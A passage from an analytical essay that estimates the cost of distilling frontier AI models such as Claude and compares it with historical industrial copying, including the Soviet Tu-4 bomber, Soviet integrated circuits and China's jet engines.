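| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 ($5 and $25) | $1.1–2.8 million | $2.3–6.0 million | $3.8–10.0 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 ($8 and $40) | $1.7–4.5 million | $3.6–9.6 million | $6.0–16.0 million |

The split between input and output tokens is uncertain. Anthropic reported that MiniMax targeted agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task in many steps, reading files and rereading its earlier work at each one. Input can therefore easily make up most of the tokens. But Lambert may have meant 10,000 to 25,000 tokens in the response alone, in which case the right-hand column is closer and the input tokens would be additional.

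Discounts could lower the bill. Anthropic charges half price for requests submitted in batches. Input that the service has recently processed and stored costs a tenth of the normal input price for Sonnet 4.5 and the two Opus models, and a fortieth for Fable 5.2. If nine tenths of the tokens were stored input, the Sonnet 4.5 bill would be $0.3–0.7 million, excluding the initial charge for storing the text.

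Subscriptions might lower the $3.6 million bill further. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The agencies don't say how much the companies saved. As a hypothetical example, if each dollar of subscription fees bought usage worth five dollars at list prices, the bill would fall to $720,000.

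Other costs raise the bill. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so these buyers went through resellers, who need their own margin. One large reseller lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses, for the accounts it expects to lose, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Older models were also more expensive. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes Claude Opus 4.1, which cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. If all 400 billion tokens had been output from that model, which nobody alleges, the bill would have been $30 million.

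So the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February probably cost a few million dollars, and almost certainly between a few hundred thousand dollars and $30 million. Anthropic attributed a larger campaign, of 28.8 million exchanges, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Under Lambert's assumption about length, those exchanges come to 288–720 billion tokens. At that spring's Opus prices, with an even split between input and output tokens, they would have cost between $4.3 million and $10.8 million, which is within the same range.

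### The price of a collection like R1's

The 16 million exchanges are far more than a basic distillation needs. DeepSeek trained its six R1 students on about 4.3 billion tokens. CNAS gives 6.4 billion and attributes this to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives about 4 billion, which also agrees with DeepSeek's own sample counts.

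If all 4.3 billion tokens were output tokens, they would cost about $65,000 from Sonnet 4.5, $108,000 from Opus 4.5 and $172,000 from Fable 5.2. A buyer would need more tokens than this, because DeepSeek generated several answers to each prompt and kept only the correct ones. If the buyer discarded three quarters of the tokens, the Sonnet text would cost about $260,000. Many companies also hide their models' reasoning traces, so a buyer might not be able to get text of this quality at any price.

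Fine-tuning a student on the collection costs even less. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Dividing the total by what a chip gets through in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent, gives

$$\text{cost} = \frac{6\,W\,K}{3600\,F\,u}\times h$$

where $W$ is the number of weights, $K$ is the number of tokens processed, $F$ is the chip's maximum number of operations per second, $u$ is the fraction of that maximum it achieves in practice, and $h$ is the rent for one hour.

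DeepSeek's largest student has 70 billion weights, and three passes through the collection make about 12.9 billion tokens. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that Nvidia's H800 chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second, that fine-tuning achieves 15–35% of that maximum, and that a chip rents for $1.50–3.00 an hour. With values in the middle of both ranges, fine-tuning the student would take about 6,100 chip-hours, or half a day on 512 chips, and cost about $14,000. With the extreme values, it would cost between about $6,500 and $30,000.

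### Compared with a frontier training run

CNAS puts the cost of a frontier training run at hundreds of millions of dollars today and cites a projection of more than $1 billion by 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and also puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023. The bills for Sonnet 4.5 and the two Opus models in the table above are between 0.1% and 2% of the cost of a $500 million run. The text for a collection like R1's costs about 0.01% of that.

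Percentages like these understate the cost of distillation because they compare the cost of the answers alone with that of a $500 million training run that produces a whole model. Everything else the distiller needs to make the copy costs far more than the answers.

Distillation doesn't replace all the work of building a model, most obviously pretraining. DeepSeek's student models began as Qwen and Llama models, which Alibaba and Meta had already paid to pretrain. A developer that wants its own frontier model usually has to pay for pretraining itself. It also needs good prompts, because a teacher model's answers show a skill only when a question calls for it, and it has to do its own reinforcement learning. Lambert points out in Interconnects that most of the compute in reinforcement learning is used to generate the model's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace.

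Researchers have also often found that a particular teacher's text unexpectedly makes a student worse, so Lambert regards working out how to use the answers as a research problem. AI companies, even those that follow the leaders, spend most of their R&D compute on experiments of this kind. Denain and Wu compared total spending on R&D compute with the cost of the final training runs behind released models. They took the totals for two Chinese companies from stock-market filings and used an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

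| Company and period | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

If copying removed the need to experiment, followers would spend a much larger share of their compute budgets on final training runs than leaders do. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is about the same as OpenAI's, and uncertainty over a single MiniMax video model could account for much of the difference between MiniMax and Z.ai. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but MiniMax did spend over $100 million in a year on compute other than final training runs. By the method above, at Sonnet 4.5 prices and an even split, its 13 million exchanges with Claude would have cost $1.2–2.9 million, or about 1–2% of its compute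 budget for the previous year.

That low price weakens one common argument for the importance of distillation. CNAS reasons that well-run firms in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't collect so much text unless it was worthwhile. But the text costs only 1–2% of the compute budget, so a firm might sensibly buy it for a modest improvement, or just to find out whether it helps.

Staff are the last big cost. In an earlier breakdown of the cost of developing frontier models, Epoch AI attributed 47–67% to hardware, 29–49% to R&D staff and 2–6% to energy. Chinese companies pay researchers less. In its April essay, Epoch AI put a junior researcher's pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. But this saving doesn't come from distillation, and a Chinese company that invented everything itself would benefit just as much.

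Some buyers use the answers mainly as a substitute for chips. The Allen Institute for AI, where Lambert works, used millions of hours of chip time to generate synthetic data for its open model Olmo 3. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, each million hours would cost $1.5–3 million. The institute got most of its hours through research grants of computing time. A company without such grants, or without enough chips, can buy text through an API and pay only for what it uses, instead of first committing to a large cluster.

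### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model on which the company built R1, gives $5.6 million as the cost of the final training alone, excluding earlier research and experiments. The figure became famous in the debate about cheap AI, but newspapers mistakenly compared it with American companies' whole budgets, which ran to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

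The NSA, CISA and FBI criticise the $5.6 million figure on other grounds, calling it misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data that DeepSeek acquired through distillation. If "true cost" means the price DeepSeek paid, the omission is probably small. The 150,000 Claude exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have cost less than $100,000, even if each had used 25,000 output tokens from Opus 4.5. The agencies say DeepSeek also distilled OpenAI, Google and xAI models, but they don't say how much data it collected from each. The total could therefore be several times larger and still be small compared with $5.6 million.

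If "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce equally good data without a rival's model, the $5.6 million figure could leave out a large amount, but nobody has estimated how much. DeepSeek published the figure in December 2024, and the agencies say it collected the distilled text from late 2024 to mid-2025, so much of that text came too late to have affected the training run the figure covers.

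If V3's final training run made up the same share of DeepSeek's R&D compute as final runs did at the three companies in the table, DeepSeek's full compute bill, including experiments, would have been roughly $25 million to $58 million. DeepSeek's share may have been different, and the estimate still leaves out salaries.

### How much compute distillation saves

A better measure of the benefit would be the difference in the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability with and without distillation. The ideal experiment is to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS notes that outsiders lack the Chinese companies' base models and training data, and that the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at frontier scale.

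In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated from public evidence that distillation probably saves compute several-fold, but less than tenfold. It called the evidence patchy and the estimate a weak guess.

The main evidence comes from DeepSeek's R1 and its Qwen students. R1 is very large but uses only about 37 billion of its weights for each token, so the second column of this table is a fairer guide to size than the total number of weights. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers.

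| Model | Weights used per token | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The student with 7 billion weights uses about a fifth as many weights per token as its teacher and keeps 95% of the teacher's MATH score, but only 69% of its GPQA score. The smallest student does reasonably well in mathematics, but its science score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI found that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score by several factors of ten on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA.

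Epoch AI is suspicious of how much the saving depends on the test, and warns against relying on either number. But the pattern makes sense, because science questions require facts, which are harder to distil than methods, and DeepSeek's collection was mostly mathematics and code.

According to a footnote in the essay, these students were trained on R1's full set of probabilities, but DeepSeek describes ordinary fine-tuning on text. The results are therefore better evidence of what an API customer can achieve than Epoch AI supposed.

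For a broader range of abilities, Epoch AI reports that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of how the Allen Institute made the model, so it could account for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens, and better data and methods probably explain some of that.

The remaining evidence concerns OpenAI's "mini" models, which the company distilled from its larger ones. Their speed suggests they may have several times fewer weights. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5-mini's only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge. OpenAI could also use its own models' probabilities and internal data, which a rival can't.

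Epoch AI admits that these cases are hard to combine into a single estimate. One saves training tokens and another saves weights, and it isn't clear how either saving converts into compute. The best available estimate is still a several-fold saving. That would greatly help a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, but not enough to match the leader.

### Comparing the ratios fairly

The bill for answers has no equivalent in the older studies. It is more like the price of the B-29 that Tupolev took apart, which was nothing, than like the cost of the Tu-4. Epoch AI's several-fold saving is a better match for the R&D costs in the Yale survey, but it covers only compute, and the survey included salaries. One can add them back with a simple formula for the copier's cost as a fraction of the original:

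$$R = \frac{c}{k} + (1-c)\,w$$

Here $c$ is the share of the original development cost spent on compute, $k$ is the factor by which distillation reduces compute, and $w$ is the copier's staff cost as a fraction of the original developer's.

Compute, including energy, makes up 51–71% of the cost of developing a model, according to Epoch AI's breakdown. If distillation cuts compute costs to a fifth and staff costs stay the same, the copy costs 43–59% as much as the original. If compute costs instead fall to between a third and a ninth, the range widens to 37–66%. If compute costs fall to a fifth and staff costs also halve, the copy costs 29–35% as much as the original.

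These figures are rough because they rest on weak estimates. The breakdown also covers earlier models, and compute spending has grown much larger since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If compute now makes up 90% of development costs, cutting compute costs to a fifth would bring the total to 28% of the original cost, even with no saving on staff.

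| What someone copied | Cost compared with the original | Costs included |
|---|---|---|
| 48 industrial products (Mansfield) | 65% on average | Research, factory equipment and the start of marketing |
| Typical unpatented products (Levin and colleagues) | Most often 26–50% | R&D |
| Major patented products (Levin and colleagues) | Most often 76–100% | R&D |
| A frontier model, with distillation | Perhaps 30–65% | Compute and R&D staff |
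| The same, counting only the text | 0.1–2% | Answers, against one final training run |

The second, third and fourth rows are roughly comparable. On that basis, distilling a frontier model is cheap, but no cheaper than copying many ordinary products was in the 1980s. It is unusually cheap for a major innovation, though, because copying those used to cost most of what the original R&D had cost. Mansfield's 65% includes factories, so the matching figure for AI would have to include the chips that serve customers. Distillation doesn't reduce the cost of those chips unless the student model is smaller than its teacher. The MATH results suggest that a developer that wants a single narrow skill can do much better than any of these averages.

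There is no comparable ratio for time. Anthropic claims that distillation delivers abilities in a fraction of the time independent development takes, and the agencies describe the savings as significant, but neither gives a number. Some steps are quick. The operators affiliated with Alibaba collected their 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, and fine-tuning a student takes hours or days. A full training run takes longer, perhaps three months in Epoch AI's example, and preparing prompts, experimenting and reinforcement learning add more time.

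Lambert doubts that the effect on the gap between American and Chinese models will be easy to measure. Mansfield's method would require the dates on which the copier and the original developer each began research and released their models. Anthropic says it watched MiniMax's campaign from data generation through to the model's launch, so it may have most of these dates, but its post doesn't give them.

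## What must the copier already have?

Text from a rival's model is cheap, but it is only useful to someone who can train a good model on it. Tupolev had an aircraft industry to draw on. A distiller needs less of an industrial base because it has nothing to manufacture. It avoids some of the obstacles that held back Soviet chip makers and Chinese jet engine makers, who already had originals to copy.

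### Soviet copies of American chips

In the early 1960s Boris Malin, a Soviet semiconductor specialist, came home from a year of study in Pennsylvania with an SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits that Texas Instruments sold. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon with many connected transistors. Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics, looked at the chip through a microscope, told Malin and his colleagues to copy it exactly, and gave them three months. This account of Shokin's order comes from the historian Chris Miller, quoted in *Soviet’s First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025), an article on CPU Shack, a website about the history of processors.

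Copying the layout was fairly easy. The maker of such a chip uses light and chemicals to transfer the circuit to the silicon as a series of flat patterns, so anyone with a microscope can see much of the design. The Soviet engineers took off the cover, traced the transistors and resistors, and made working drawings.

Making the chip required more than 300 operations, and Malin's team of 250 people had to learn them all from scratch. Setting up pilot production took from 1962 to 1965. Factory production didn't really begin until 1969, seven years after Texas Instruments had started mass production.

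Simple arithmetic explains part of the difficulty. Suppose each of $n$ operations ruins a share $d$ of the chips that reach it. The yield $Y$, the share that still work at the end, is

$$Y = (1-d)^n$$

A process with 300 operations yields 74% if each operation loses 0.1% of the chips, but only 5% if each loses 1%. Real defects are less evenly spread, but the calculation shows how a factory can do every step almost as well as its rival and still throw away most of what it makes. Its engineers can't learn which steps are going wrong by examining a working American chip under a microscope.

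Low yields remained a problem for decades. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) cites an estimate that the Soviet chip industry would have produced ten times as much in the same buildings with American processes and equipment. According to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), companies outside the Communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors, the chips that do a computer's main calculations, in 1983. On fragmentary evidence, the agency suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that. Small production runs also made yields harder to improve, because a large run quickly shows which steps ruin the most chips.

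Soviet engineers sometimes changed a design because they couldn't make the original. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) describes their copies of the Texas Instruments 7400 series. The first Soviet circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones. Later versions added a transistor to stop another from saturating, which would make it slow to switch off. American makers could solve this problem by treating selected parts of the chip with gold, but that required very precise processing. The CIA judged that the relevant Soviet technology was five to seven years behind. Tupolev had similarly changed the skin thickness in his copy of the B-29 to suit Soviet mills.

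The same thing happened with Intel's 8080 microprocessor, which an institute in Kiev began copying in August 1976, two years after its launch. Yakovlev writes in *The Story of the Soviet 8080 Processor* (2021) that the layout of the Soviet version differed considerably from Intel's, and he dates the first prototypes to 1977–78. In 1985 the CIA put the copy five years behind the original, perhaps because it counted from a later stage of production, and gave lags of three to seven years for the nine copies it charted. The Kiev institute also copied the 8086, but Yakovlev writes that the Soviet Union never produced anything similar to its successors, the 80286 and 80386.

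Acquiring equipment helped the Soviet Union narrow the West's lead in microelectronics. From the early 1970s to the early 1980s it obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment, many of them illegally, and by American estimates the lead shrank from 10–12 years to four to six. But equipment also depends on suppliers of good materials. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, an early kind of computer memory, with enough documentation to build duplicates. The factory was rated to make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, about 4% of its capacity for that period. The CIA reported that the Japanese equipment worked and blamed poor Soviet metals.

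### China's jet engines

A modern fighter's turbofan engine burns fuel in compressed air, and the hot gas spins a turbine. The gas is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades, which survive because makers grow each one as a single crystal with internal channels for cooling air. A copier can saw a blade open to measure the channels and have a laboratory identify the alloy. But, as with heat-treated steel, the copier can't tell from the finished part the exact temperatures its maker used.

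Gilli and Gilli note in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that a difference of a tenth of a millimetre can significantly affect how an engine's parts work together. They add that military engines require machine tools more precise than any that commercial companies have or need, and that only a handful of producers in the world have the expertise to make modern aircraft engines.

China began developing a fighter turbofan, the WS-10, in the 1980s. Its engineers had foreign engines to study: the CFM56, an American-French airliner engine that China imported that decade, and the Russian AL-31F, which arrived in the 1990s in imported Su-27 fighters. Even so, Chinese fighters relied on Russian engines for many years. The J-15, a carrier aircraft modelled on a Soviet prototype bought from Ukraine, used them, as did early J-20 stealth fighters. The air force first displayed J-20s with Chinese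 engines in public in 2021, more than 30 years after work on the WS-10 began.

A copied engine that works nearly as well as the original may be useless. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), also by the Gillis, notes that the American F-35 has only one engine, so even a 0.1% chance of engine failure would be unacceptable. A student model that answers somewhat worse than its teacher is still useful for many jobs, and its developer can sell it while improving it. Small flaws therefore matter much less in distillation than in engine building, at least until customers give the model long tasks in which one mistake does lasting damage.

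### Has imitation become harder?

The Gillis use cases like these to challenge a common assumption in the study of international relations, that countries behind the technological leader can catch up cheaply by copying. They argue that this used to be true of weapons but no longer is. Germany quickly matched Britain's new battleships before the First World War. It had no significant aircraft industry at the start of the 1930s but was at the forefront of aviation three years later. By contrast, the Gillis find that China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite a globalised economy and extensive cyber espionage.

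They attribute the change to growing complexity. By their count, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million. More components mean many more ways for two of them to interfere with each other. The trend seems clear, although the figures probably depend on what one counts as a component, since the Tu-4 already had some 105,000 parts in 1947.

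According to the Gillis, copying is worthwhile only if it is fairly easy for the copier to acquire the necessary capabilities and for the innovator's knowledge to spread. They think complexity has undermined both conditions, and that knowledge spreads less easily because much of it is now unwritten.

The capabilities needed to copy a product may be generic or specific to that product. A century ago, car makers could turn to aircraft and tanks with the machines and skills they already had, and Rolls-Royce was delivering a very good aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. The main obstacles were raising capital and producing on a large enough scale. Today, a laboratory, machine tool or skilled workforce developed for one product is often of little use for another. The Soviet Union learned through a spy ring how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but its milling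 machines weren't accurate enough to make them. Japan was rich and technically advanced when it developed its F-2 fighter from the American F-16, with American help, yet the result was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much to produce.

The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China may trail the United States in stealth aircraft but is ahead of everyone else. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat that China's industrial base also lags in engines and aerospace software. Their reply is a fair defence of their claim about matching the leader, but it doesn't answer Farley's point that imitation can take a country to second place, which may be enough to threaten its neighbours. The J-20 also later received Chinese engines, which suggests that some of the barriers the Gillis describe delay a determined copier for decades but don't stop it.

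### What a distiller needs

Under the Gillis' first condition, distillation is more like the copying of a century ago than like copying an F-22. A distiller needs a lot, but most of it is generic. A company can rent chips by the hour, and the same chips can train a model on Claude's answers or on other data. The training text also transfers easily between models. DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 samples without rewriting them for either family. By contrast, when Soviet engineers tried to reuse the IBM 360 computer's microcode, the lowest level of its software, it was almost useless to them because their circuits ran at different speeds.

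| What a distiller needs | How it can get it | What it may still have to do itself |
|---|---|---|
| A capable base model | Download an open-weight one | Pretrain its own if no published model is good enough |
| Compute for training | Rent it, or buy chips | Raise the money and, in China, find enough permitted chips |
| Tasks and test environments | Download or buy some | Build the rest and run the reinforcement learning |
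| Engineers | Hire them | Experiment to find out which data and methods help its model |
| Compute to serve users | Rent it, or buy chips | Keep enough capacity for its customers |

The base model is the most valuable item in the table and, for now, the easiest to get. Pretraining costs far more than the answers do, yet anyone can download Alibaba's or Moonshot's pretrained models for free. That could change, because it depends on other companies' decisions. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases. It also noted that Meta, once a strong advocate of open models, had reportedly planned to keep its next one closed, though Meta later said it would eventually offer open versions. Companies can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, but an old base model becomes a worse starting point each year.

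Reinforcement learning requires more preparation. For a programming task, a developer might need a copy of a software project with a known fault, an isolated computer where the model can edit and run the code, and tests that show whether the repair worked. The model attempts thousands of such tasks, and each attempt uses compute. Epoch AI expects that companies with little compute will have to set up these environments and do the training themselves, even if they distil. A rival's model can help with some of this work, such as scoring the student's attempts.

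Of the things a copier needs, engineers are the most like what Tupolev needed. They have to keep thousands of chips working together, notice when a training run is going wrong and decide which mixtures of data to try. Unlike Tupolev's engineers, they can have a language model do some of the work. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, when it was announced, matched Claude Fable 5, then one of the best American models, on a test of writing kernels. Kernels are the low-level programs that determine how efficiently a chip runs a model. Anyone who downloads K3 gets some of that skill. But the leading companies can use more copies of better models for their own research, and Epoch AI thinks this may widen their lead.

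### How large the student has to be

A developer can't choose just any downloaded model as the student. DeepSeek trained its R1 students on the same collection, so the differences between them come from their size and the models they started from. The table below shows four of them. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, on which R1 itself scored 79.8%. On the science test GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 46.5 percentage points above chance, and the last column shows how much of this margin each student kept.

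| Student's weights | AIME score | Share of R1's AIME score | Share of R1's science margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 72.6% | 91% | 80% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 87% | 73% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 70% | 52% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 36% | 19% |

On the easier MATH test, even the smallest student kept 86% of R1's score. On AIME and GPQA, scores fell quickly as the students got smaller. The two smallest students started from versions of Qwen that specialise in mathematics. That may explain some of their weakness in science, but it should have helped them on AIME, where they also fell well behind.

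A model stores both its methods and its facts in its weights, so a small model has room for fewer of them. R1 uses only 37 billion weights for any one token, but different tokens use different weights, and it has 671 billion in total. Its storage is therefore much larger than Epoch AI's comparison suggests, and about twenty times that of the student with 32 billion weights. Epoch AI says it would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

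A near-frontier student might need to be about as large as Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 40 times as many as DeepSeek's largest R1 student and almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, the largest open-weight model before it. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it ranked third on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

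American companies don't publish the sizes of their models. scaling01 infers from a remark by Michael Truell, the head of the coding company Cursor, that some recent Claude Opus and GPT models have about 1.5 trillion weights, and mentions a rumour that Claude Mythos has 10 trillion. If the first figure is right, K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is larger than some of the models it competes with. Moonshot did not end up with a small model, whatever it gained from distillation. One example can't show that K3 needed to be this large, and a better-trained model half the size might have done as well.

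Even adapting a downloaded model of this size takes a lot of computing hardware. Ordinary fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, for the weight itself and the numbers that training keeps alongside it. For K3 that is about 45 terabytes, enough to fill 560 Nvidia H800 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At the rents used earlier, $1.50–3.00 an hour per chip, they would cost $20,000–40,000 a day. Shortcuts such as LoRA need considerably less memory. Many companies could afford to fine-tune K3, but pretraining such a model from scratch is a far larger undertaking.

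### The compute gap

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. American spending has grown much larger since then. The yearly totals given earlier for the two Chinese companies add up to less than 4% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This second comparison exaggerates the gap, because the Chinese totals are at least a year older and cover only research and development, while Anthropic's figure includes serving its customers.

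MiniMax and Zhipu are also small companies by Chinese standards. Alibaba and ByteDance run large data centres, so a tenfold gap between these particular companies doesn't mean a tenfold gap between the two countries. Still, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about $4 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1, its first reasoning model.

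Epoch AI thought in April that the overall gap had probably not changed much over the years but might soon grow, as American companies finished data centres with millions of chips. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. If the compute gap grows, the several-fold saving from distillation will cover less of it.

American export controls, which have changed several times since 2022, restrict which AI chips companies may sell to China. They have little effect on distillation itself, because the teacher's owner supplies the compute that writes the answers and fine-tuning a student takes comparatively little. They matter much more for pretraining a model like K3, the experiments that precede it, reinforcement learning and serving millions of users. Epoch AI notes that Chinese companies could keep getting around the controls in part by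 smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud, but leaves open how hard that will be.

The lasting solution would be for China to make enough advanced chips itself, but that brings back the difficulties of copying a physical product. Nvidia's best chips come from factories in Taiwan that use lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which is not allowed to sell its most advanced machines to China. A Chinese chip maker can study an Nvidia chip under a microscope, as Malin studied the SN-51, and still be unable to match the Taiwanese factories' yield. A distiller can do without its own industrial base only as long as it can rent or buy chips made by someone else.

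### Making more copies

The two kinds of copying differ most once the first copy works. Each of the roughly 850 Tu-4s that followed the first needed its own aluminium, engines, tyres and hours of factory work. Each also differed slightly from the last, so inspectors had to check every aircraft.

Copying the weights of a finished model is like copying any other computer file. If each of K3's weights takes up one byte, the file is 2.8 terabytes, and downloading it at one gigabit per second takes a little over six hours. The downloader can then compute a checksum, a short number derived from the whole file, and compare it with the publisher's. If the two match, the copy is almost certainly identical to the original. Later copies are as good as the first, so there is no equivalent of a factory's yield, the share of its products that are free of defects.

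Running a copy does require hardware. At one byte per weight, K3 needs at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and in practice perhaps 40, in five servers of eight, to leave room for the users' text. Renting 40 chips at $1.50–3.00 an hour each would cost about $0.5–1.1 million a year. Storing each weight in half a byte, as is common, would roughly halve the number of chips. One installation can answer many users at once, but each additional installation needs its own set of chips.

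Compute therefore limits how many copies can run at the same time, as factories limited how many bombers the Soviet Union could build. scaling01 argues that in a race or a war between the United States and China, a country with a million of the newest chips could run more copies of a model, and run them faster, than one with only older chips. In peacetime, an open-weight developer can get around this limit because other companies can run its model for their own customers. For example, American cloud companies can host K3 on chips that Moonshot may not be allowed to buy.

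## Does copying teach the copier to build its own?

Copying a product can train the people who copy it. After the Second World War, for example, Japanese manufacturers progressed from copying Western products to inventing their own. Whether a copier can make that move depends on what its engineers learn from copying. In distillation, much of the learning happens inside the student model, so the engineers may learn less.

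### What engineers learn from someone else's product

Tupolev's engineers had to work out how strong each part of the B-29 needed to be only because Soviet mills couldn't roll metal to the American thicknesses. Malin's team could trace an American chip but had to learn how to make one. In both cases the engineers learned most where copying failed. Stalin's demand for an exact copy of the B-29 worked against this kind of learning, because engineers didn't need to know what a repair patch was for to reproduce it.

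Tupolev's bureau later designed bombers of its own, including the Tu-95, which drew on the Tu-4, its copy of the B-29. But Tupolev had been designing aircraft since the 1920s, so he could add what he learned from the B-29 to the great deal he already knew. Soviet chip designers, who had less prior knowledge to build on, copied Intel's 8086 but never produced anything like its successors.

Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) gives the standard explanation for differences like this. It defines a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and use it commercially, and argues that this ability depends mostly on related knowledge the firm already has. The argument is based partly on studies of individual learning, including one in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP,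 much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

A firm builds up this background as a by-product of its own research and manufacturing. It can't easily buy it, because a newly hired expert doesn't yet know the firm's products and procedures. Written as a formula, Cohen and Levinthal's model is roughly

$$z = M + \gamma(M)\,(S + K)$$

where $z$ is the technical knowledge a firm gains, $M$ is what its own research produces, $S$ is what leaks out from its rivals, and $K$ is what comes from outside the industry, for example from universities. The factor $\gamma(M)$ is the absorptive capacity, the share of the outside knowledge that the firm can use, and it rises with the firm's own research. Suppose there are 100 units of outside knowledge, and a firm that produces 10 units itself can use 30% of them. It gains 40 units. If doubling its own research raises the usable share to 50%,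 it gains 70. The 10 extra units of research have brought in 20 more from outside.

By the same logic, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field gradually loses the ability to tell which new developments matter, and returning gets more expensive each year. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout.

They tested the theory on 1,719 business units of 318 American firms, using research spending from 1975 to 1977 and answers from the Yale survey of research managers. They had no direct measure of learning. But if firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where outside knowledge is useful but hard to absorb, and basic science is usually harder to absorb than applied science. The spending fitted this prediction. R&D spending was higher by about 0.19% of sales for each extra point of relevance, on a seven-point scale, that managers gave a basic science. For an applied science,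 it was lower by 0.08% of sales per point. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms even seemed to do more research where their findings leaked more easily to rivals, although economists usually expect leaks to discourage research.

This indirect evidence suggests that firms act as if their own research helps them learn from others, but it doesn't measure how much they learn.

### What distillers learn

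Cohen and Levinthal also consider the extreme case in which a firm could use outside knowledge without any expertise, so its own research would add nothing to its absorptive capacity. Distillation is closer to this extreme than copying a bomber was, because most of the absorbing happens through training. When a student model trains on a teacher's solution to a geometry problem, the ability ends up in the student's weights, and nobody at the company has to understand the solution. If the company loses access to the teacher, it still has the improved model, but its engineers may know little more about how to make the next one.

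Copiers learn even less about how the teacher's maker trained it. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), who heads a Georgetown University research centre and used to sit on OpenAI's board, separated distillation from the theft of "algorithmic secrets", such as model designs, the sequence of training steps and practical know-how. Such a secret may take only a few sentences to write down. Researchers often take these secrets with them when they change jobs, and in 2023 a hacker took some from OpenAI's internal messages. Sixteen million answers from Claude might help a student model write code as Claude does, but an engineer might still not learn from them how Anthropic trained Claude.

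A good objection to all this is that engineers learn a lot from running a distillation programme. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026), writes that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part, especially prompts with environments that the developer can later use for reinforcement learning. Choosing the teacher is hard too. Two leading open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and the best teacher is often a smaller model that nobody expected. Engineers can identify it only by training students and testing them. After a few years they know a lot about selecting data, running tests and doing reinforcement learning, all of which they would need to build a model without distilling a rival's.

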